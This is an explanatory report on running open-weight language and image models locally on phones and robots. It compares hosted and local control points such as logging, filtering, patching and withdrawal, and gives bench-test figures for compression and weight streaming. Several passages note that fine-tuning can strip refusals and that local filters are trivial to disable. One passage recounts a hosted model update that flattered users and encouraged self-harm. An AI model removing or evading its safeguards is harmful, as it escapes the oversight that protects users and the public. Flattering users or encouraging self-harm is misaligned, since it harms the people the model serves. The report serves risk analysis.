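# Open-weight AI models on phones and in robots, and what local running means for control and misuse

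## What open-weight models, local running and robot models are

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights, the numerical values learned in training, anyone can download and run on their own hardware. Most people know AI through hosted models such as ChatGPT, which runs on servers controlled by its provider, OpenAI. Users send requests to these servers over the internet, and the host can read the requests, refuse some of them and close the senders' accounts. A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up most of those powers. People now run downloaded models on phones and, with some qualifications, on the computers that steer robots. It is an open question which ways of preventing misuse still work when no company hosts the model.

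### Weights, and who holds them

A language model is a calculation that takes in text and scores every token that might come next. Tokens are pieces of text, often only part of a word. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The weights are the numbers inside the calculation, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts its training text well. Weights are also called parameters, and developers usually describe a model's size by how many it has, so a "7B" model has seven billion.

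Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data, and it needs far less computing power than the original training. Developers use it to make a model decline harmful requests. Anyone who has the weights can also use it to remove that behaviour.

Many developers call such models "open source", which usually overstates what they have published. Under the Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition, version 1.0, an open-source system must come with its weights, its complete training and running code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Everyone must also be free to use, study, modify and share it for any purpose. Meta's Llama models do not meet this definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, notes that Meta attaches restrictive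 licence conditions and does not release the training code.

The distinction matters less for misuse than for science. Anyone who wants to run or alter a model needs the weights, while the training data and code mostly help people reproduce it or check how it was made. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) doubt that a licence can do much to prevent the uses it forbids. They cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban in the licence.

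A model can also run on a phone without being open-weight. Google supplies Gemini Nano, a closed model, as part of Android, and McCullough (2026), in *Gemma 4*, reported that it reached over 140 million devices. Apps send requests to it through AICore, a system service that keeps the model up to date and runs safety checks. Apple builds a closed model of about three billion parameters into its operating systems. Open and closed models can use almost the same technology. McCullough also announced that Gemma 4, which Google releases for free under an open licence, is the base for the next generation of Gemini Nano. Google manages Gemini Nano on the user's phone, while Gemma 4 can run without anyone managing it.

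### One request by two routes

Suppose someone uses a hosted model to help write a letter to their landlord. Their phone sends the request to the provider's servers, normally with something that identifies the account. A filter, often a smaller AI model, may check the request before the main model processes it. The main model writes the letter, a second filter may check it, and the server sends it back. The provider can keep a record of the whole exchange.

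To run a model locally, the user downloads a file of weights once and loads it into memory with a free program such as llama.cpp. The device's own chips then process each request and generate the reply as text. The user needs no account, and no data has to leave the device. If the developer supplied a filter with the weights, it also runs on the user's machine, and Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call such tools trivial to disable. Anything the developer trained into the weights themselves is harder to remove, though fine-tuning can remove it.

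Closed models on phones fall in between. Google's filters check what goes into Gemini Nano and what comes out, but according to Google's *Gemini Nano* documentation, AICore stores no record of either. Google can therefore block a harmful request on the phone without learning that someone made it. Apple's *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025) also describes guardrails on input and output, which the company keeps updating. In its usage terms, Apple reserves the right to restrict or disable its AI features. The terms do not distinguish features that run on the phone from features that run on servers, so it is unclear how far Apple could shut off the on-device model for one user.

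| Measure | Hosted model | Closed model on a phone | Open-weight model run locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log requests | The provider can | Possible in principle; Google does not for Gemini Nano | Nobody outside the device can |
| Filter requests and replies | The provider, on its servers | The phone's software | Only software the user chooses to keep |
| Block an account | The provider can | Apple reserves a right to restrict access | There is no account |
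| Patch a fault | The provider, for every user at once | The phone or system maker, through updates | The developer can offer a new version, which users can ignore |
| Withdraw the model | The provider can | Apple reserves a right to disable features | The developer can stop offering downloads, but existing copies keep working |

Two OpenAI releases from 2025 show how much the last row matters. In April the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. In August it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues counted as having more than three million downloads a month. OpenAI cannot roll back those copies. It acknowledged this at release in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), writing that determined attackers could fine-tune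 the models to get past refusals and that the company would then be unable to add safeguards or revoke access.

Hosting a model does not make it safe. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, attackers still get past providers' safeguards at a high rate. But a host that notices a successful attack can respond the same day. Sites such as Hugging Face, where developers publish weights, can also take a published model down. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* argues that this can slow the model's spread, although it does not remove copies people have already downloaded.

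In a middle case, a user runs an open-weight model on rented cloud servers. This gives the developer no more control than before, but the cloud company can identify the customer and cut them off. The price of hardware helps explain why people rent. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) reports that running Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open-weight models of its time, required at least eight data-centre processors, which cost about $200,000 without the servers to put them in. As long as the strongest open-weight models need equipment like that, data-centre operators usually have a say in who runs them, whereas a model that fits on a phone can run without their involvement.

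### Fitting a model into a small computer

Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026) tested two phones in *LLM Inference at the Edge*, one with 8 gigabytes of memory and one with 12. A model has to share that memory with everything else on the phone. The phones also had no fan, so sustained work heats them until they slow down. Developers have several ways to fit a useful model into the available memory.

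The simplest method is quantization, which rounds each weight so that it can be stored in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts a model to roughly a quarter of its size, usually with a modest loss of quality. OpenAI's smaller open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, has 20.9 billion parameters and would fill about 42 gigabytes at 16 bits each. OpenAI stored most of the weights at 4.25 bits, which cut the file to just under 14 gigabytes and let the model run on an ordinary laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory. Neither of the two phones had that much memory.

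The same model, gpt-oss-20b, is also a mixture-of-experts model, which means it contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for any one token. Each layer has 32 experts, and a small routing calculation picks four, so only 3.6 billion of the model's parameters are used for each token. This reduces computation but not storage, because the next token may need different experts and the device has to keep them all available.

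Apple worked around part of that problem for a closed model it announced in June 2026. The full model, with 20 billion parameters, stays in the phone's flash storage, which is large but slow, and the phone copies only the one to four billion parameters that a request needs into working memory. Swapping experts for every token would take too long, so the system picks a set when it processes the request and changes it only occasionally. This technique, called weight streaming, doesn't depend on the model being closed, so developers of open-weight models could presumably use it too.

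A language model reads text faster than it writes it. It can process many tokens of a request at once, so reading speed is limited by how much arithmetic the chip can do. It writes the reply one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch the model's active weights from memory again, along with its stored results for the text so far. Writing speed is therefore limited by how fast memory can deliver this data. *Building Fully On-Device GUI Agents with Mobile NPUs* (2026) reports that a phone's dedicated AI chip took about as long to write one token as to read 82. A phone can therefore read a long email quickly but be slow to answer it, and a single speed figure means little unless the tester says whether it is for reading or writing.

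Many image generators instead use a diffusion model, which starts from a grid of random noise. At each step, the model estimates the noise in the grid, guided by the user's description, and removes some of it. After several steps, a picture is left. Each step is a full run of the model, so using fewer steps produces the picture faster.

### Models that move robots

A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" and outputs robot movements. Developers usually build one by taking a model already trained on images and text from the web and training it further on recordings of robots at work. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), a review of the field, defines these models as ones that generate the control commands themselves, which excludes a chatbot that only chooses among ready-made skills. Some of these models use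 diffusion, refining a random sequence of motions the way an image generator refines random pixels.

Robots, like phones, carry a small computer with limited memory and power, and may have to work without a network. A robot also can't wait long for its next movement command. If the model runs on equipment the owner holds, no provider can see the instruction or refuse it.

*Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) compares 22 of the main robot models, including the hardware their developers reported. Every model with named hardware ran on a powerful desktop or data-centre processor or in the cloud, even though most recent ones have between three and seven billion parameters, which might seem small enough for a phone. Small computers built into robots appeared only in split systems, where a large model runs elsewhere and a light one on the robot adjusts its output. A few newer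 models are much smaller, including SmolVLA, which has 0.45 billion parameters and was designed for consumer hardware.

A "locally run" robot is currently often one whose model runs on a nearby gaming PC. If the robot's owner also owns the PC, no outside company hosts the model, just as if it ran inside the robot's body. Using a separate PC affects where the robot can go more than it affects control, because the robot stops being useful when it loses its Wi-Fi connection to the PC.

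### What users gain

Privacy is the benefit people mention most. *Local AI Governance* (Sokhansanj, 2025) describes researchers who used local models to strip patients' names from radiology reports, and lawyers who worry that a cloud provider's logs could expose confidential communications with clients. Local models also work on aeroplanes and in places with poor coverage. The user pays no fee per request, but does pay for the device and the electricity.

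Running a model locally also makes its owner less dependent on a provider. A provider can raise its prices, change a model without notice or close the service, but a downloaded model stays as it was. Its owner can fine-tune it for a language that large companies neglect, or use it for political work that a provider's filters would block by mistake. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists decentralized power among the benefits of open weights, along with safety research, which often needs access to a model's internals. But it also warns that people can modify such models at will, use them without oversight and spread them irreversibly.

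These benefits and that loss of control mostly have the same cause. When a model runs on the phone, a medical record can stay off a company's servers, and so can a fraudster's draft. But some of the benefits are available without the loss of control. Closed models on phones already offer privacy and offline use with no fee per request, while the maker keeps its filters and its power to update the model. They can't offer independence from the maker or the freedom to change the model. The case for open weights on phones therefore has to rest mainly on those two benefits, and the freedom to change the model also lets people remove its safeguards.

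### What different kinds of evidence can show

Bench tests run a particular model on a particular device and measure its speed, memory use and heat. They can show that the model runs on that device, but not how many people run it or what they use it for. Trend data give an estimate of how long it takes a much smaller model to match a level of ability first reached by a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. That estimate applies to future models only if the pattern holds.

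In robot trials, researchers count successes on chosen tasks, but a robot that does well in one kitchen may fail in another. In safety experiments, they try to make a robot do something dangerous or to remove a model's safeguards. One success proves that this can be done, at least by people with their skills, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because someone else may try harder.

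Field records, such as police cases, security companies' findings and incident reports, are the only direct evidence that misuse has happened. They are inevitably incomplete, because a locally run model leaves no log with a provider and investigators often cannot tell which model a culprit used. Legal analysis can identify who has a duty or a power at each control point, meaning each place between developer and user where someone could set a limit, but field records are needed to show whether anyone enforces that limit.

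## Bench tests of language models on phones

Whether a language model runs on a phone depends mostly on how much memory its weights take up, and how fast it generates text depends mostly on how many bytes the chip has to fetch for each token. Two short formulas, one for memory and one for speed, account for much of what testers measured on phones in 2026.

### Two formulas

The memory a model needs, in bytes, is its number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by 8, because a byte has eight bits. A model with 1.5 billion parameters at 4 bits each needs 0.75 gigabytes (GB). A 27-billion-parameter model needs 54 GB at 16 bits, 13.5 GB at 4 bits and 3.8 GB at 1.125 bits.

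Real files are usually somewhat larger, because developers keep the most sensitive weights at higher precision and add scale factors that convert the small stored numbers back into usable ones. *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026), by PrismML, a US start-up that compresses models, gives the size of a good 4-bit build of a 27-billion-parameter model as 18 GB. It adds that an iPhone with 12 GB of memory lets an app use only about 6 GB for the model. That space must also hold the model's stored results for the text so far.

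A phone's maximum text generation speed, in tokens per second, is its memory bandwidth (the bytes its memory can deliver per second) divided by the bytes read per token. A dense model, one without separate experts, uses all its weights for every token, so the chip reads the whole model each time. The table assumes a bandwidth of 60 GB per second, roughly that of recent top-end phones.

| Parameters | Bits per weight | Memory needed | Top writing speed |
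|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 4 | 0.75 GB | 80 tokens per second |
| 27 billion | 16 | 54 GB | 1.1 tokens per second, if it fitted |
| 27 billion | 4 | 13.5 GB | 4.4 tokens per second, if it fitted |
| 27 billion | 1.125 | 3.8 GB | 16 tokens per second |

Real phones run slower than these ceilings. Tummalapalli and colleagues tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model on an iPhone 16 Pro, where it peaked at 40.5 tokens per second, about half the figure in the table. The same model reached 12.2 tokens per second on their Galaxy S24 Ultra. The two phones ran different software, and the researchers caution that their results reflect hardware and software together, so a slow result doesn't prove that a phone's hardware is slow.

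The formula better predicts how speed changes with model size. PrismML's *Bonsai-8B-mlx-1bit* reports that the company's 8-billion-parameter model writes 44 tokens per second on an iPhone 17 Pro Max. The Decoder's *Bonsai 27B is a full open reasoning model*, citing PrismML's white paper, gives about 11 tokens per second for the 27-billion-parameter model on the same phone. The larger model has 3.4 times as many parameters and takes about four times as long per token.

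In a mixture-of-experts model, only the experts in use count towards the bytes read per token. Every language model above 30 billion parameters in the phone tests below has this design.

### Models that fit in memory

Google's Gemma 4 family, released in April 2026, includes two models meant for phones, E2B and E4B. The "E" stands for "effective", since roughly two or four billion parameters handle the main computation, while large lookup tables can stay in storage. According to Google's *Bring state-of-the-art agentic skills to the edge with Gemma 4* (2026), E2B needs less than 1.5 GB of memory on some devices, with 2-bit and 4-bit weights. The company also reports that its software can process 4,000 tokens of input in under three seconds.

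These are Google's own figures. The same announcement gives writing speeds for two small computers, 7.6 tokens per second on a Raspberry Pi 5 and 31 on a Qualcomm chip for industrial devices, but none for a phone. The models are easy to install through AI Edge Gallery, Google's free app for Android and iPhones, which runs them on the device and lets them carry out multi-step tasks.

In July 2026, PrismML released a much larger model, Bonsai 27B, made from Qwen3.6 27B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In the phone version, each weight is either −1 or +1, and groups of weights share a scale factor that sets their size. The sign takes one bit per weight and the shared factors add an eighth of a bit, so the file is 3.9 GB.

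So few bits cost some quality. In PrismML's own tests on 15 benchmarks, the average score fell from 85.0 for the original to 76.1 for the phone version, and the losses were uneven:

| Skill | Original | Phone version |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 95.3 | 91.7 |
| Programming | 88.7 | 81.9 |
| Using tools and acting as an agent | 80.0 | 66.0 |
| Following instructions | 78.4 | 65.8 |

Image understanding also fell by 13 points. PrismML writes that tool use "stays within a few points of full precision", which fairly describes its 5.9 GB laptop version (74.0) but not the phone version. Notebookcheck's *AI without the cloud* makes a similar complaint, that the model is weakest in the skills AI agents need.

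For a phone owner, the obvious alternative to a 27-billion-parameter model stored at about one bit per weight is an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, which also takes up roughly 4 GB. PrismML's headline comparisons are with other models of about 27 billion parameters, so they don't show which of the two a phone owner should choose.

Much smaller models are also useful for narrow jobs, even on older hardware. *On-Device Function Calling in Google AI Edge Gallery* (Zheng, Ferev and Law, 2026) reports 142 tokens per second on a Pixel 7 Pro from 2022 for Google's FunctionGemma, which has only 270 million parameters. The model turns a spoken command such as "turn on the flashlight" into the matching instruction for the phone, but it isn't suited to general writing such as drafting a letter.

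### Heat and battery

In a test from March 2026, Tummalapalli and colleagues measured how much their two phones slowed because of heat. Each phone ran Qwen 2.5 1.5B at 4 bits and wrote the same long essay on consciousness 20 times, with a one-second pause between runs. The room was at about 22°C.

The iPhone 16 Pro lost about 40% of its peak speed. It reached 40.5 tokens per second at first but averaged about 25 from the third run on. Its speed settled near 23.7 in the last four runs, when the operating system rated the phone as hot. Most of the drop came within the first two minutes.

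The Galaxy S24 Ultra slowed less, from 12.2 to about 10.4, but only because the researchers took steps to keep it cool. They left the screen off and had the software read the prompt in small pieces, so reading 258 tokens took a minute and a half. In earlier runs without these limits, Android forced the graphics chip down to its lowest speed. An ordinary app would probably do worse than the published figure.

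Ten tokens per second may be enough for a chat. *EnerInfer* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people read about 4.8 tokens per second on average, so even a phone slowed by heat generates text faster than most people read. But many recent models generate a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and PrismML benchmarked Bonsai in this mode. At 11 tokens per second, a user would wait more than seven minutes for 5,000 tokens of reasoning before the answer began.

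Zou and colleagues also measured heat. At full speed, the back of a phone passed 42°C, their limit for comfort, within 100 seconds and 45°C within 200 seconds. Lowering the frequencies of the AI chip and the memory cut the power those two parts drew by 44%, and the phone still generated more than 10 tokens per second. The whole device's power draw fell by at most 11%, because the screen and other parts keep drawing power. With the default settings, polishing a text on the phone drew more than 1.38 times as much power as sending the job to a server, so keeping the text private uses some extra battery.

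Battery use depends heavily on the model. Ehsani, Giamattei and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability Is Not Linear*, ran eight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on a Galaxy S25 Ultra. Each model summarised the same short text 30 times in at most 100 tokens, with 200 seconds of rest between runs. The smallest model used about 50 joules per summary and the largest more than 300. A large phone battery holds roughly 70,000 joules, so one summary uses very little of the charge, but a hundred with the largest model would use over 40%.

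Ehsani and colleagues judged models of up to about three billion parameters fast enough for conversation. The 8- and 9-billion-parameter models took well over 10 seconds per summary. All of these models ran only on the phone's general-purpose processor, and software that used the graphics or AI chip might be faster.

The one exception was OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with about seven billion parameters in total. It used about as much energy as a dense model with one or two billion, but still needed memory for all seven billion.

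### Streaming weights from storage

Weight streaming, which Apple uses for its closed 20-billion-parameter model, removes that requirement by leaving most of the experts in storage until the model needs them. For each token the model writes, the program repeats these steps at every layer:

1. The model's routing calculation, or router, scores the layer's experts and picks a few of them.
2. The program looks for those experts in a store that it keeps in memory. The chip can use any expert it finds there at once.
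3. The program reads the missing experts from storage. To make room, it usually discards the ones that have gone unused longest.
4. The layer combines the experts' outputs and passes the result to the next layer.

In a simple program, the chip sits idle during step 3. While the chip is still working on the current layer, a faster program predicts which experts the next layer will need and starts reading them. If the data arrives in time, the read adds no delay.

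When a model reads a prompt, each token uses only a few experts, but hundreds of tokens together use nearly all of them. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *EStream* that prompts of 512 tokens used between 80% and 98% of the experts in three models. Their program therefore loads the experts in groups and runs all the prompt's tokens through each group before discarding it. On a OnePlus 15 with prompts of about 4,000 tokens, this took 4% to 23% longer than keeping every expert in memory but used roughly a sixth to a quarter as much memory.

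### From demonstration to usable speed

*LLM in a flash* (2023), by Apple researchers, describes how to run models larger than a device's memory. The device fetches less data and reads it in larger continuous pieces. *Autoresearching Apple's "LLM in a Flash" to run Qwen 397B locally* (Willison, March 2026) reports that the developer Dan Woods applied these techniques to Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which has 397 billion parameters and uses 17 billion per token. The model wrote more than 5.5 tokens per second on a laptop with 48 GB of memory.

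Five days later, on 23 March, the developer anemll posted a video of the same model running on an iPhone 17 Pro (*iPhone 17 Pro Demonstrated Running a 400B LLM*). The phone has 12 GB of memory, and the model would need at least 200 GB even when compressed, according to Sohail (*iPhone 17 Pro Successfully Demonstrated Running A 400B Large Language Model*). The model generated 0.6 tokens per second, or about one word every two seconds.

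That speed is close to what the second formula gives if the weights are read from storage instead of memory. At 4 bits each, 17 billion active parameters require reading 8.5 GB per token, and a phone's storage delivers only a few gigabytes per second. One commenter under anemll's post called the result "practically speaking entirely useless" and doubted that the phone had enough memory left for more than a short text.

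Smaller models had already run faster. Zou and colleagues cite PowerInfer-2, a 2024 system that ran a 47-billion-parameter model on a phone at 11.68 tokens per second. To increase speed, a developer could read less data per token, reuse more of what was already in memory, or read data while the processor does other work. Two projects from autumn 2026 show how much speed depends on implementation details.

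**Routide.** *Paging the Experts* (Shams, September 2026) describes Routide, a program that runs a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen on an iPhone 17 Pro Max. The files take up 20.4 GB of storage, but the app's measured memory use peaked between 1.9 and 2.7 GiB (a GiB is about 7% more than a GB). It wrote roughly 1.8 to 3.2 tokens per second, so a 128-token answer could take over a minute.

A small change in the size of the store in memory had a large effect. The model has 40 layers and uses eight experts in each, so one token needs 320 experts. A store of 512 MiB holds 303 of them. The program had always discarded an expert by the time the next token needed it again, so no request found its expert in memory. With 576 MiB, the store held 341 experts, and about 39% of requests found theirs. Shams calculated that if the program had discarded experts at random, 19% of requests would have found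 theirs even with the smaller store, so the sharp drop comes from the rule for discarding experts as well as from the amount of memory.

Routide predicted that the most important expert for one token would be needed again for the next, so that it could be fetched early. This was right 61% of the time, but in a live test with the larger store, the predictions saved no time because all 1,491 predicted experts were already in memory.

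Shams is unusually open about failures. Shams planned 14 requests for one series but stopped when the phone warmed up during the twelfth, as the rules set beforehand required. Shams didn't test whether the model's answers were good, or whether a smaller model that fits in memory would have served the user better.

**Millie 2.** In November, *Millie 2* (Krause, 2026) brought a much larger model to a usable speed. The model, also called Millie 2, is a compressed version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. It has 177 billion parameters and uses about 6.7 billion of them per token. The main version averages 2.54 bits per weight and is a 56.3 GB file. While the model generates text, an iPhone 18 Pro with 12 GB of memory keeps about 5.5 GB of the weights in memory and the rest in storage.

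Millie 2's real advance is its speed of 14.1 tokens per second, more than 20 times that of the 397-billion-parameter model demonstrated on a phone in March. It is faster partly because it uses far fewer parameters per token and partly because of how it chooses experts. Krause describes Millie 2 as about five times as large as models previously demonstrated on phones, but this overlooks the March demonstration.

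Each of Millie 2's 48 layers has 512 experts. The program keeps 32 per layer in memory, and each token uses ten. While the previous layer is still working, the program estimates which experts the next layer will need and adds a bonus to the scores of those already in memory. A missing expert therefore usually has to score clearly higher than those in memory before the program fetches it. In Krause's test, this bonus cut the average number of experts fetched per token and layer from 5.1 to 1.45. The phone can often complete a single read while the previous layer is still computing.

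When the token arrives, Millie 2's router may choose only among the experts in memory, so it sometimes uses lower-ranked ones. This is faster but can change the answer. Routide always waits for the experts its router ranks highest, so streaming doesn't change its output. To limit the harm to Millie 2's answers, Krause trained the compressed model under the same restriction, adjusting the scale factors while leaving the stored codes fixed.

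According to the second formula, streaming slows Millie 2 only slightly at its best speed. The chip reads about 3.5 GB of weights per token, comprising ten experts per layer and the weights outside the experts. At 14.1 tokens per second, that is about 49 GB per second. PrismML's figures for Bonsai, which is held entirely in memory, imply about 43 GB per second on the previous year's iPhone.

Long texts create a second storage problem because the model keeps results for every token it has read. For a million tokens, these take 13.1 GB even when compressed, more than the iPhone's entire memory. Krause leaves most of them in storage too. A compact index of the whole text stays in memory, and the program uses it to estimate which passages matter for the next token. As with experts, it gives a bonus to passages already in memory.

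### How fast Millie 2 is in practice

The headline speeds come from the best runs. The figure of 14.1 tokens per second, measured without a fan, covers only the first 128 tokens of a longer answer. Over 8,192 tokens, Krause measured an average of 8.8 tokens per second.

With a million tokens of context, the best speed for generating an answer was 9.9 tokens per second, with a fan cooling the phone. The phone loaded saved results from earlier processing of nearly a million tokens of US drug regulations, and timing began after it had processed the question. In a separate measurement at that length, the phone processed further text at about 61 tokens per second. At that rate, a million tokens would take about four and a half hours, although the early parts of a document probably go faster.

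Krause also ran a smaller version of Millie 2 for one hour on battery without external cooling, which is closer to ordinary use. This version is a 36.9 GB file that stores most weights as −1, 0 or +1. It generated 29,001 tokens at 8.06 per second, and the battery fell from 75% to 40%.

That is about 830 tokens per percentage point of charge. For Bonsai 27B on an iPhone 17 Pro Max, The Decoder reports PrismML's figure of 672 tokens per percentage point, with slight slowing after about five minutes. The phones differ, so the comparison is loose. Still, a model with more than six times as many parameters seems to need no more energy per token, which fits what Ehsani and colleagues found with OLMoE.

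### How well Millie 2 performs

Most of the quality scores come from GPUs, the processors data centres use for AI, not from phones. Krause programmed the GPUs to apply the phone's limits on which experts and passages were available. The table gives results for the main version unless otherwise noted. The original model ran on servers throughout.

| Test | Millie 2 | Original model | Where Millie 2 ran |
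|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond: 198 graduate-level science questions | 91.9% | 90.4% | GPUs simulating the phone |
| LiveCodeBench v6: 1,055 programming problems | 90.5% | 91.2% | GPUs simulating the phone |
| HumanEval+: 164 short programming tasks | 92.1% | 95.7% | GPUs simulating the phone |
| SWE-bench Verified: 500 real software faults to repair | 77.4% | 80.6% | Servers, with both kinds of streaming |
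| Terminal-Bench 2.1: 89 command-line tasks | 68.5% | 73.0% | Servers, streaming experts only |
| WebArena Lite: 70 tasks in a web browser | 64.3% | 61.4% | iPhone 18 Pro |
| AndroidWorld: 116 tasks in Android apps | 69.0% (smaller version) | 75.9% | Galaxy S26 Ultra |

Millie 2 beats the original by three questions on GPQA Diamond and two tasks on WebArena Lite, differences too small to mean much. Its losses on longer programming work are more plausibly a real effect of compression and streaming. The smaller version loses more, falling to 84.3% on GPQA Diamond and 53.9% on Terminal-Bench.

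The simulation seems to be a fair stand-in for the phone. Krause ran the same texts through the model on GPUs and on an iPhone, and compared the probabilities it gave to each possible next token. The average gap was about 0.006 on a standard measure. In another of Krause's tests, the main version differed from the original model by 0.071 on the same measure, so moving from GPU to phone changes the model's behaviour much less than compressing it does.

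In the two agent tests on phones, the phone ran the model that chose each action. A separate computer ran the browser or an emulated Android device, carried out the actions and graded the result. The tests therefore show that a phone can run a model that chooses the actions for tasks of up to 30 steps, but not that it can run the model and the apps at the same time.

For very long texts, the evidence again comes mainly from GPUs. Krause hid the facts needed to answer 64 questions in book texts of about 990,000 tokens. Millie 2 answered 47 correctly when set to keep less of the text history in memory, and 54 when set to keep more. The same compressed model answered 51 correctly with its full history available. Krause published the phones' answers to only one question about the drug regulations, and both were correct.

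A model with high scores can also be slow to answer. In the long-text test, the model could use up to 49,152 tokens to reason and answer. At the speed of the one-hour battery run, generating that many would take about 1.7 hours and use nearly 60% of a full charge. The delay and battery drain mostly don't matter to a person willing to leave the phone plugged in overnight, including someone with harmful intentions.

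Krause publicly released the weights and code. A model that fixes about three-quarters of the faults in SWE-bench Verified can therefore run on a phone, without a provider or cloud company that could identify the user. Neither Krause nor PrismML reported testing whether the compressed model still refuses harmful requests.

### What the tests leave out

Nearly all these results come from expensive, new or almost new phones. Ehsani and colleagues tried mid-range and cheap phones first, but those lacked the memory and cooling to run the models reliably. Similarly, among iPhones, only the iPhone 17 Pro, Pro Max and Air get Apple's closed 20-billion-parameter model, according to *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*. Storage matters too, since Millie 2's main file would fill almost half of a 128 GB phone.

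The testers also controlled conditions more tightly than everyday use allows. Tummalapalli and colleagues tested one unit of each phone in a cool room with a single prompt. Ehsani and colleagues shut down background activity and let the phone rest after every summary. Someone using a phone in the sun, with an old battery and a navigation app open, should expect lower performance. Other apps may slow a model only slightly, though. When Zou and colleagues ran a model alongside common apps such as a video player, a browser and a messenger, it kept at least 89% of its speed.

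Many of the most impressive figures come from developers testing their own systems. PrismML measured Bonsai, Shams measured Routide and Krause measured Millie 2. All three released their systems, so others can check the speeds on their own phones.

None of these tests measures how many people use the models. When Notebookcheck wrote about Bonsai in July 2026, it had no ready-made app, and its audience was mainly developers and hobbyists. Gemma 4 already had an app that anyone could install. Far more people may therefore be running a small model than one of the large models that set the records.

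## Bench tests of image models on phones

A language model on a phone writes text one token at a time, but an image generator works on the whole picture at once and runs its main network only a few times. The model must still fit in memory, but speed depends mostly on how often the network runs and how much arithmetic each run takes. Small research models can make a picture on a phone in about a second, while Bonsai Image 4B, a much larger open-weight model, takes about nine seconds.

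### Where the time goes

A typical image generator for phones has three parts. A text encoder turns the user's description into numbers, a denoising network removes noise step by step, and a decoder turns the result into a picture. The denoising network works on a compressed grid, which for a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels may have only 128 by 128 positions. The total time is roughly:

time per picture = text encoding + (number of steps × time per step) + decoding

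In *SnapGen* (2025), Chen, Hu and colleagues timed these parts on an iPhone 16 Pro Max. Their denoising network, built at the social media company Snap, has 379 million parameters. For a 1,024-pixel picture, each step took 274 milliseconds and the decoder took 119, while text encoding took negligible time. A picture therefore takes 1.2 seconds with four steps and 2.3 with eight. The time they advertise, about 1.4 seconds, falls between the two. With 50 steps, the same network would need almost 14 seconds.

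### Training for fewer steps

Early diffusion models needed several hundred steps to produce an image. Zhao and Hou (2024) report in *MobileDiffusion* that better numerical methods and extra training had cut that to fewer than ten by January 2024. Their own model, made at Google, needed one step. It had 520 million parameters and produced a 512-pixel image in half a second on high-end iPhones and Android phones.

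Zhao and Hou got down to one step by fine-tuning an ordinary diffusion model to turn a noisy picture into a clean one in a single run. Training scored each result in two ways. One score measured how far the result was from the real picture, and the other came from a second network, called a discriminator, which learns to tell real pictures from generated ones. Both networks started from the same trained diffusion model, and the fine-tuning took fewer than 10,000 iterations.

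Chen and colleagues trained their small model using a discriminator and a teacher, a much larger model that already worked in a few steps. The small model learned to imitate the teacher's output and could then produce good pictures in four or eight steps.

### Shrinking the network

The other way to save time is to reduce the computation in each step. Attention, the operation that relates every part of a picture to every other part, is an obvious target because the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of positions. Doubling a picture's width and height gives four times as many positions and requires about sixteen times as much computation for attention.

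Chen and colleagues kept this kind of attention only in the part of the network that handles the picture at its lowest resolution. This cut the time per step by 24% on an iPhone 15 Pro and slightly improved picture quality. They also replaced the network's standard filters with a kind that needs less computation, then widened some layers to recover the quality lost in the swap. These two changes together made the network another 2.4 times as fast.

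The decoder mattered just as much. On the same phone, the decoder from SDXL, a popular image model for PCs, took 9.5 seconds on the graphics chip and ran out of memory on the AI chip. The decoder from a newer model, Stable Diffusion 3, ran out of memory on both. Chen and colleagues trained a replacement with 1.4 million parameters instead of about 50 million. It took 174 milliseconds and reconstructed pictures almost as accurately as Stable Diffusion 3's decoder.

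Later work has further reduced the computation each step needs. *EdgeDiT* (2026) reports that removing redundant parts of a diffusion transformer, a newer type of denoising network, cut its parameters by 20–30% and made it 1.65 times as fast on a device. In *DreamLite* (2026), a step at 1,024 pixels takes 104 milliseconds on a Snapdragon 8 Gen 3, a high-end Android chip, and a whole picture takes about one second.

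DreamLite's text encoder has about two billion parameters and is too slow on a phone, so the developers encoded common prompts in advance and stored the results. That version reaches its full speed only with one of those prompts. It is therefore worth checking whether a published time covers everything between typing a new prompt and seeing the picture.

### What a larger model costs and buys

PrismML, the company behind the Bonsai language models, took the opposite approach in May 2026. It compressed the weights of FLUX.2 Klein 4B, an image model of about four billion parameters, without changing the model's structure. In the one-bit version, the denoising network shrank from 7.75 GB to 0.93 GB. According to PrismML's *Introducing 1-bit and Ternary Bonsai Image 4B*, the complete package with text encoder and decoder takes 3.42 GB, while the original takes 15.97 GB and does not fit in an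 iPhone 17 Pro Max's memory. The phone unloads the text encoder after processing the prompt, so generating a 512-pixel picture uses an average of 1.5 GB of memory.

| Model | Parameters | Picture width | Steps | Time per picture | Device |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileDiffusion (January 2024) | 520 million in total | 512 pixels | 1 | 0.5 seconds | High-end phones |
| SnapGen (2025) | 379 million in the denoising network | 1,024 pixels | 4 to 8 | 1.2 to 2.3 seconds | iPhone 16 Pro Max |
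| DreamLite (March 2026) | about 390 million in the denoising network | 1,024 pixels | 4 | about 1 second, with prepared prompts | Snapdragon 8 Gen 3 |
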